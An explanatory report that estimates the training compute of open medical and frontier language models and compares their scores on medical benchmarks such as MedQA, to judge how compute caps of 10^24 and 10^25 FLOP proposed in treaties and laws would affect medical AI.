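# How well medical language models perform when training compute is capped at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

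## What would a compute cap restrict, and how is medical skill in language models tested?

A compute cap forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. Its supporters want to stop developers from building a system too capable to control, but the cap would also hold back useful models, including those that answer medical questions. Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Proposals and laws often use the figures 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a century to reach 10^24 FLOP. Developers get there in weeks or months by running thousands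 of chips together.

### How a language model learns

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage, a training program feeds the model a large body of text. At each position, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token before the adjustment, and the pretraining loss is the average over many positions. Perplexity is another way to express this loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The model learns medical knowledge as a by-product of this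 training, because text from a pharmacology textbook is hard to predict without some representation of what drugs do.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching correct solutions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits this last stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

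Few developers of medical models pretrain a model themselves. Most start from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Some then do continued pretraining, which is more next-word training on text from one field, such as medical papers, before post-training the model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A cap on training runs does not restrict test-time compute, which is the computing a model uses while it answers, for instance on a long chain of reasoning.

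### Why limit computing, and what speaks against it

A cap on training compute is an indirect way to limit dangerous capabilities. Limiting the capabilities themselves would be ideal, but nobody can know what a model can do until after its training, when it may be too late, according to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that advocates halting the development of AI far more capable than humans. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. Outsiders can check it too, since large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and a company that rents out those chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code.

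Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws, and lower loss tends to accompany better performance on practical tasks. Compute also tracks cost, as Heim and Koessler point out, so a threshold affects the richest developers rather than small ones.

Critics attack the link between training compute and capability. Scaling laws hold for a fixed method and fixed data, and both keep improving. The development of more efficient training algorithms, which Barnett (2025) calls algorithmic progress, reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance over time. MIRI cites an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold a year and adds that recent data suggest a faster rate. At threefold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in just over two years. *A Rosetta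 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one common scale to measure such trends, also gives estimates above earlier ones. The law firm Cravath (2026) concludes that legal definitions written in FLOP might not be sustainable.

MIRI proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well as capping compute. Models below the cap would then improve far more slowly than they would under a cap alone, so any estimate of medical losses depends on whether the research restrictions are included.

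A further difficulty is that much of a model's ability now comes from work done after pretraining. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning (further training of a finished base model) usually uses around 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has since argued that training compute is breaking down as a proxy for ability, because distillation, synthetic training data and reasoning training can use significant compute that the rules often don't count.

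A compute cap has to specify which computation counts. The recitals of the European Union's AI Act suggest including all compute meant to enhance a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, arguing that scaling laws describe pretraining and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A cap also needs a convention for counting operations, because chips can work with numbers of different precision. Whether a model close to the cap is legal could depend on these choices.

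Heim and Koessler conclude that compute works well as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer examination, but that it should not by itself determine what restrictions a model ultimately faces. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal overview, similarly calls thresholds imperfect but among the best options available for triggering scrutiny. Using a threshold as a ban has a greater effect on harmless medical models, because it prevents anyone from training them, whereas a filter requires their developers to file reports and run evaluations.

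### Where 10^24 and 10^25 come from

The idea of a worldwide ban on training above an agreed level of compute goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The 10^24 figure comes from MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires advance approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models can stay in use, but nobody may post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP. The draft also allows for exemptions, including for medical technology.

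MIRI deliberately set the limit below the frontier. It estimates that two strong open-weight models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, were trained with about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. It does not consider the frontier models of that time dangerous in the relevant sense. It argues that the limit should leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, and because methods will improve in the one or two years before any treaty takes effect. MIRI describes even this limit as a gamble and expects negotiators to revise the number.

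The 10^25 figure comes from the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the system secure. The Act does not forbid the training run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty, about 30 models had passed this threshold by 2025, the first of them GPT-4. A cap at 10^25 is therefore hypothetical, but examining it shows how much of the loss in medical skill a limit ten times looser than 10^24 would avoid.

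The main proposals of 2026 do not suggest a different compute threshold for a ban. MIRI's May summary repeats the 2025 thresholds. In June, the AI company Anthropic proposed a US framework that also starts at 10^25 FLOP. The Decoder reported that it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. Like the EU's threshold, Anthropic's would trigger duties rather than a ban. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would require independent testing and let the government block or delay dangerous deployments.

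Anthropic had earlier supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. Much of the current frontier therefore used less than ten times the compute that a 10^25 cap would allow, a smaller gap than many outsiders had assumed.

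Other proposals from 2026 use different kinds of limits. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests minimum shares of a company's compute for serving customers and for safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) models a 15 percent cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity. None of these translates into a fixed FLOP ceiling, so the loss of medical skill under each would need a separate estimate.

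### Four kinds of medical test

The oldest and most common kind of test is the multiple-choice exam. MedQA, which Jin and colleagues released in 2020, has questions modeled on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and guessing scores 25 percent on the usual version, which has four options. The English test set has 1,273 questions, so a model that scores 90 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way, and a one-point lead at that level means little. Near the top of the scale, the error rate is more informative than the score, because a rise from 90 to 95 percent halves the mistakes.

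HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, tests models on realistic health conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, and the model writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with points for desirable content and deductions for harmful or unhelpful content. A second language model checks the reply against every criterion. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin. A reply can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for referring her to her clinician about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The score is the total divided by the 22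 points available, so a reply that meets all four positive criteria and avoids both faults scores 1.0. A reply that meets all of them except addressing her fear of needles, but also invents clinical information, gets 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, or 0.36.

A HealthBench score is therefore the share of available points earned, so 0.5 does not mean that half the answers were right. HealthBench has no guessing baseline like MedQA's 25 percent, and an empty reply would score about zero. Physicians writing without AI help averaged only 0.13, probably more because of the format than their competence, since 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness and a doctor's short reply misses many of them. The choice of grader can also affect scores. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 in the original study and about 0.51 when Inspect Evals reran the test on 250 of the conversations with a small, cheap grading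 model. Scores from different set-ups should not be compared.

Simulated consultations test whether a model can gather the information it needs to make a diagnosis. In AgentClinic (Schmidgall et al., 2024), the model under test plays the doctor and begins with very little information. A second language model plays the patient, a third supplies examination and laboratory results on request, and a fourth judges whether the final diagnosis is correct. The doctor model has a limited number of turns, and its score is the percentage of cases it diagnoses correctly. It must name the disease without a list of options, so guessing would score close to zero. Models score lower on AgentClinic than on MedQA partly because they have no options to choose from and partly because asking good questions is difficult.

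The fourth kind of test supplies images or patient records. VQA-RAD is a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. Many have yes-or-no answers, and guessing gets about 50 percent of those right. Tests that ask a model to detect findings on chest X-rays often report an F1 score instead. F1 combines precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of real findings that the model reports) in the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 has no fixed chance level. For example, if 10 percent of X-rays show a collapsed lung, a program that reports one on every image has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. In tests that use records, a model typically reads a patient's chart and answers questions about it, and the chance level depends on whether the answers are multiple-choice or free text.

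### What a gap between two models can mean

Suppose a small medical model scores 20 points below a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its day, on one of these tests. Training compute is only one possible cause, so the 20 points don't necessarily measure the effect of a compute cap. The frontier model may also be two years newer and benefit from algorithmic progress, its developers may have used better post-training, and the two models may have been trained on different amounts of medical text. Meditron, an open medical model from late 2023 built on Meta's Llama 2, differs from any current frontier model in all these respects.

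Narrower comparisons can partly separate the effects of compute, medical training, and newer methods and data. Models of different sizes that one developer released together share most of their methods and data, so a gap between them mostly reflects compute. A base model and a medical model built from it differ mainly in the added medical training. Comparing two models trained with equal compute in different years shows what newer methods and data contributed. Distillation makes all three comparisons harder to interpret, because a small model trained on a frontier model's answers benefits from compute that its own FLOP count doesn't include.

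## How much computing went into the open medical models and the frontier models?

Few developers publish the FLOP they spent on a model. Most developers of open-weight models do publish the model's size and the amount of data they trained it on, and anyone can estimate training compute from those two numbers with a standard formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes during training. Text processed twice counts twice toward D.

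### Where the 6 comes from

Each parameter in a language model is, roughly speaking, a weight. When the model reads a token, it multiplies each weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. This forward pass ends in a prediction of the next token. The training program then runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. This takes 4 FLOP per parameter, with one multiplication and addition to calculate how the weight affected the error and another to carry the error back to the previous layer. Together, the two passes take 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

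Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, gives the same rule but says that N must be the number of active parameters, not the total, for mixture-of-experts models. These models divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so using the total would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 31.

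When a developer does not publish D, Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. Epoch AI often has to guess the utilisation, so it prefers to count operations when it can.

### Meditron-70B worked in full

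Meta trained Llama 2 70B, the base model of Meditron-70B, on 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, then continued the pretraining on medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. Their collection holds 48.1 billion tokens. They set 1.4 billion aside for validation and trained on the other 46.7 billion, which adds

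6 × (70 × 10^9) × (46.7 × 10^9) = 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP.

The medical stage added 2.3 percent to the base model's compute (2.4 percent counting the whole collection). The total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under 10^24.

The team ran this stage on 128 A100 chips in a university cluster, at 40,200 tokens per second. At that speed, processing the 46.7 billion tokens takes about 13 days, while pretraining Llama 2 70B would have taken about 19 months. Universities can specialise large models but lack the computing power to create them, so a compute cap would affect medical developers mainly by limiting the base models available to them.

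Other medical models added even less compute. Saama AI Labs made OpenBioLLM-70B from Llama 3 70B using eight H100 chips, according to the model card on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. The card gives no token count, but a full month on those chips at 40 percent utilisation would come to about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.1 percent of the compute used to train the base model. For MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists about 400,000 medical questions used to train the models on a stronger model's answers. At 1,000 tokens per question, one pass over them would take about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for the 27B model, a negligible share of its total.

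### The open models in three bands

The table applies the formula to medical models and to strong general models that anyone can download. These figures include the base model's pretraining and, for Meditron and Kimi K2.5, the continued pretraining. The two gpt-oss figures come from chip-hours, and the figures for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Grok-3 are outside estimates.

| Band | Model (developer) | Base model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
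|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^24 | MedGemma 4B (Google) | Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 9.6 × 10^22 |
| Under 10^24 | Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B (Alibaba) | – | 3 billion | about 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Under 10^24 | gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | – | 3.6 billion | unpublished | about 3 × 10^23 |
| Under 10^24 | Qwen3 30B-A3B (Alibaba) | – | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| Under 10^24 | OpenBioLLM-8B (Saama) | Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
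| Under 10^24 | Meditron-70B (EPFL and others) | Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2.05 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | MedGemma 27B (Google) | Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | – | 5.1 billion | unpublished | about 3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Baichuan-M2 (Baichuan) | probably Qwen2.5 32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
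| 10^24 to 10^25 | Baichuan-M3 (Baichuan) | probably Qwen3 235B-A22B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | OpenBioLLM-70B (Saama) | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | – | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | – | unpublished | unpublished | 2.1 × 10^25 |
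| Above 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | – | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^25 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | – | unpublished | unpublished | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^25 | Grok-3 (xAI) | – | unpublished | unpublished | 4.6 × 10^26 |

None of the medical models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Meditron-70B, OpenBioLLM-8B and MedGemma 4B took less than 10^24, and the other four took more.

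The five strongest open general models here (DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 235B-A22B, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5) also fall below 10^25 FLOP. The open models that exceed it, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, mostly date from 2024 and are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts designs have since let developers build larger models with less compute. Still, GLM-5, released in February 2026, is not far below 10^25 FLOP. A successor with the same number of active parameters would exceed that level after about 42 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba had already used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025.

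Some rows are less certain than others. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for questioning patients and making medical decisions. Baichuan appears to have built it on Qwen3 235B-A22B, and its predecessor M2 on Qwen2.5 32B. M2 would stay between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP even if its base were a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which with 36 trillion training tokens would come to 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The token count for Qwen3 Next is also less certain, but even 36 trillion tokens would leave that model under 10^24 FLOP.

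### The problem of gpt-oss-120b

Training compute is hardest to estimate for OpenAI's larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens", but it gives the training time as 2.1 million H100 chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The chips would have performed 7.5 × 10^24 operations in that time at full speed, or between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10^24 at the usual utilisation of 30 to 50 percent.

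MIRI's figure of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP would require 67 percent utilisation. That seems high, especially for a mixture-of-experts model, since these are harder to run efficiently.

Based on the 6ND formula, the true figure may be lower than either estimate. With 5.1 billion active parameters, gpt-oss-120b would have had to process 70 to 120 trillion tokens to use 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is at least twice as many tokens as any other model in the table. If OpenAI used fewer than about 32 trillion tokens, 6ND gives less than 10^24 FLOP, and the chips must have spent much of their time waiting for data or doing work the formula doesn't count.

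gpt-oss-120b has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b, yet its training took almost ten times as many chip-hours. OpenAI must have trained the larger model on far more tokens, run the training less efficiently, or both.

A regulator could therefore arrive at 7.5 × 10^24, about 3 × 10^24 or less than 10^24 FLOP for the same training run, depending on whether the rule counted the chips' capacity, their likely output or the operations the model needed. All three figures are below 10^25, but under a 10^24 cap the choice of method could decide whether a model of this kind was legal. This matters for medicine because gpt-oss-120b is one of the better open models at answering health questions.

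### Estimates for the frontier models

The leading American companies publish neither N nor D for their best models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the same group's database, gives a 90 percent interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The lower end of that interval is just under the European Union's threshold, so GPT-4, supposedly the first model to cross it, may not have done so.

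Epoch AI had even less information about GPT-4o and inferred its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted a curve of score against compute using models with known training compute, then read off the compute that matched GPT-4o's score. The median estimate across benchmarks was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI warns against using compute estimates made this way to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because benchmark scores were used to make the estimates. GPT-4o's position in the table is therefore not evidence that more compute produces better medical answers.

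The benchmark method also makes sizeable errors. Epoch AI tested it by leaving out models with known training compute and estimating their compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and several were much too high. The method put Llama 3 70B at 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24, and Qwen2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator who relied on these estimates would have wrongly placed both models above 10^25 FLOP.

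A curve fitted to older models is likely to overestimate the compute of newer ones, partly because better algorithms let newer models reach the same scores with less compute. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

Epoch AI's list dates from mid-2025 and has no figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Epoch AI could not have estimated one with its benchmark method, which it does not use for reasoning models because their scores depend partly on how long they reason before answering. It placed OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 above 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that OpenAI had the hardware and had probably started from a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The same argument would put GPT-5 above 10^25 FLOP but would not give a specific figure.

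Of the figures on the list that Epoch AI considers precise, the highest is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3, based on the size of xAI's chip cluster, the training time and the company's statements. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, Epoch AI gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### How far a 10^25 cap is from the frontier

A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP would have about one forty-sixth of the compute used to train Grok-3, a frontier model. According to Anthropic's December disclosure, most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is at most ten times a 10^25 cap and a hundred times a 10^24 cap. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, adds that many of those models used considerably less and that outside estimates have typically been too high.

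Anthropic has also clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The 6ND estimates for open models leave those stages out. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 used 5.9 and 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, which is at least one-seventeenth and one-fifteenth of the compute used by a Claude model just under 10^26 FLOP. Including their post-training would raise these fractions somewhat.

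Anthropic's disclosure gives an upper bound but no figure for any particular model, and the word "most" means that some of the strongest models may exceed it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and assumes in some calculations that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26, which would be 30 times a 10^25 cap. That figure is a guess, and Nesov's earlier figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, also 3 × 10^26, now looks several times too high. The disclosure also covers only Anthropic's models, and xAI's figures show that other companies have used more compute.

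According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because it means that smaller and less visible clusters can produce very capable models. It is good news for medicine, since developers working under a cap could come closer to the frontier than the older estimates implied. Compute alone also explains less of any lead that Claude models have over Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5, so more of that lead must come from better algorithms, data and post-training, which a simple limit on FLOP would not restrict.

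### What the formula leaves out

The 6ND formula estimates the compute needed to train a model to predict the next token in existing text. It leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones, which adds little compute for short texts but more as texts get longer. It also leaves out larger amounts of compute used by newer training methods, and developers and regulators disagree about which of these methods should count.

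In the reinforcement learning stage, the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or 2N operations. Learning from it takes another 6N, so each token takes about 8N in total if the model learns from all of them.

MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 20 percent more than the 3.3 × 10^24 that 6ND gives for pretraining its base model. Post-training could account for the difference, although MIRI does not break the number down. An addition of that size would not move any model in the table to another band, except possibly Meditron-70B, which came out before this kind of training was common and did not use it. GLM-5 is the open model closest to 10^25, and it would have to generate and train on about 10 trillion tokens in reinforcement learning to get there. At the lower boundary, gpt-oss-20b would reach 10^24 if OpenAI had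 used a little over twice as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. OpenAI post-trained it with methods similar to those behind o3 but has not published how much compute this took.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Nvidia used Qwen3 30B-A3B to rewrite web pages into about 2.1 trillion tokens of training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, a small open model. At 2 FLOP per token for each of the 3 billion active parameters, generating those tokens took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and reading the original pages took a similar order of compute. Pretraining Nemotron 3 Nano, with 3.5 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens, took 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the data would change the total by only a few percent.

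If the rule also counts the training of Qwen3 30B-A3B, the model that generated the data, Nemotron 3 Nano goes from well below 10^24 FLOP to above it. Qwen3 took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than Nemotron 3 Nano, and the two together come to about 1.2 × 10^24. Such a rule would also count the same training run again for every model that later used Qwen3's output, so the sum over many models would far exceed the computing actually done.

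Omitting the teacher model's compute matters most for the medical models in the table, because it affects MedGemma. Google pretrained the Gemma 3 models by distillation (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). For each token of training text, a larger teacher model assigned a probability to every possible next token. Google sampled 256 of these tokens and trained the smaller model to match the teacher's probabilities for them. This gives the smaller model more information than the text alone, since it also learns which other tokens would have been reasonable.

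The teacher had to do a forward pass over the training text to produce those probabilities. If it had 100 billion active parameters, that took 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Gemma 3 27B, more than the 2.3 × 10^24 used to train the 27B model itself. The total of 5.1 × 10^24 would still be below 10^25. The total for the 27B model would exceed 10^25 only if the teacher had more than about 275 billion active parameters. For the 4B model, a teacher with about 113 billion would raise the total above 10^24, ten times the figure in the table. These calculations assume that Google ran the teacher separately for each model. If it saved the teacher's outputs and reused them, we would need a rule for dividing the teacher's compute among the models.

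Counting the teacher's own training would have a greater effect. Both MedGemma models would then belong at least in the same band as the teacher that used the most compute. If that teacher took more than 10^25 FLOP, MedGemma 4B would move from the smallest entry in the table to the highest band. The same applies to the medical stage, where Google again used a large teacher to answer medical questions and write 200,000 new ones.

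Epoch AI's database follows a convention between these extremes. It includes the base model's pretraining in a model's total and records fine-tuning in a separate column. Meditron-70B's total is therefore more than 8 × 10^23 FLOP, of which its medical developers performed only 2.0 × 10^22. Epoch AI also counts operations the same way at any numerical precision and counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. A developer who counted it as one would report half as much compute, so a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to comply with a 10^25 cap.

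## How do scores on written medical questions rise with training compute?

Scores on MedQA, the set of licensing-exam questions, rise steeply as training compute approaches 10^24 FLOP and only slowly above 10^25. The table below sorts models into the compute bands of the previous section. Its scores come mainly from Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* and the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next version of the model. The table also includes MedMCQA, which has 4,183 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedXpertQA, a much harder set covering 17 specialties. MedXpertQA questions have about ten options each, so guessing scores about 10 percent. The MedXpertQA scores here are for its 2,450 text questions.

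| Band | Model | MedQA (%) | MedQA errors (%) | MedMCQA (%) | MedXpertQA, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10^24 | OpenBioLLM-8B | 59.0 | 41.0 | 56.9 | – |
| Under 10^24 | MedGemma 4B | 64.4 | 35.6 | 55.7 | 14.2 |
| Under 10^24 | MedGemma 1.5 4B | 69.1 | 30.9 | 59.8 | 16.4 |
| Under 10^24 | Meditron-70B | 70.2 | 29.8 | 66.0 | – |
| Under 10^24 | Qwen3 VL 4B | 76.8 | 23.2 | 63.7 | 17.5 |
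| 10^24 to 10^25 | OpenBioLLM-70B | 78.2 | 21.8 | 74.0 | – |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | MedGemma 27B | 87.7 | 12.3 | 74.2 | 25.7 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.1 | 9.9 | 78.8 | – |
| Presumably above 10^25 | GPT-4o | 86.5 | 13.5 | 76.1 | – |
| Presumably above 10^25 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0 | 8.0 | 79.7 | 36.2 |
| Presumably above 10^25 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 7.4 | 81.1 | 43.1 |
| Presumably above 10^25 | o3 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 54.6 |
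| Presumably above 10^25 | Gemini 3 Flash | 94.3 | 5.7 | 85.2 | 67.7 |
| Presumably above 10^25 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.1 | 4.9 | 86.1 | 78.2 |

The only grounds for putting the Gemini models in the last band are Google's hardware and the models' frontier performance. Scores overlap between bands. MedGemma 27B and DeepSeek-R1 both beat GPT-4o on MedQA with less than a tenth of its training compute, if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is about right.

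### Why the rows are not equal

Meditron-70B's score of 70.2 percent is the best of several results. The model scored 59.8 percent straight after its medical pretraining, with five sample questions and answers in the prompt. Its developers then fine-tuned it on MedQA's training questions, which raised the score to 65.4 percent. Letting the model reason before it answered gave 67.8 percent, and taking the majority answer from five attempts gave 70.2 percent.

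MedGemma 27B used extra computing at answer time to reach the 87.7 percent Google reported, while most other models Google tested answered each question once. The two OpenBioLLM scores come from that model's developer. Google's 2026 report gives MedGemma 27B 85.3 percent on MedQA and 21.8 percent on MedXpertQA. Google had changed its prompts by then, which it says sometimes made a significant difference, and it seems to have tested the version that also reads images instead of the text-only one.

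Prompting can affect scores more than the gap between compute bands does. A timeline of MedQA scores in *UltraMedical*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 81.4 percent and GPT-4 with Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method, at 90.2 percent. That 8.8-point difference is larger than the 5.6 points between MedGemma 27B and o3.

### Separating compute from method

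Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard allows a fairer comparison because Vals AI tested all 95 models itself on the same set of questions. It drew 2,000 questions at random from the dataset and also made versions with racial stereotypes inserted, to check whether the stereotypes changed the models' answers. The next table combines the leaderboard's results with the compute estimates from the previous section.

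| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Score (%) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^23 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | about 7 × 10^23 | 62.6 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 3 × 10^24 | 91.4 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 90.8 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 94.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | about 6 × 10^24 | 84.8 | 15.2 |
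| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 94.3 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 88.2 | 11.8 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 83.9 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | unpublished | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | unpublished | 96.5 | 3.5 |

The three Llama 3.1 models are especially useful for comparison because Meta released them together and one falls in each compute band. The 70B model took about nine times the compute of the 8B model and scored 22 points higher. The 405B model took about six times the compute of the 70B model and scored 3.5 points higher.

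To compare steps of different sizes, we can work out what share of the errors would remain after a tenfold increase in compute:

share remaining = (E₂ / E₁)^(1 / log₁₀(C₂ / C₁))

E₁ and E₂ are the error rates of the smaller and larger model, and C₁ and C₂ are their training compute. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the formula gives 0.39, so a tenfold increase in compute would remove about 61 percent of the errors. From 70B to 405B, a tenfold increase would remove only 28 percent. The larger gpt-oss model used about ten times as much training compute as the smaller one and makes half as many errors. In Google's tests of the general Gemma 3 models, the 4B version scored 50.7 percent and the 27B version 74.9 percent, which works out to 39 percent fewer errors per tenfold increase.

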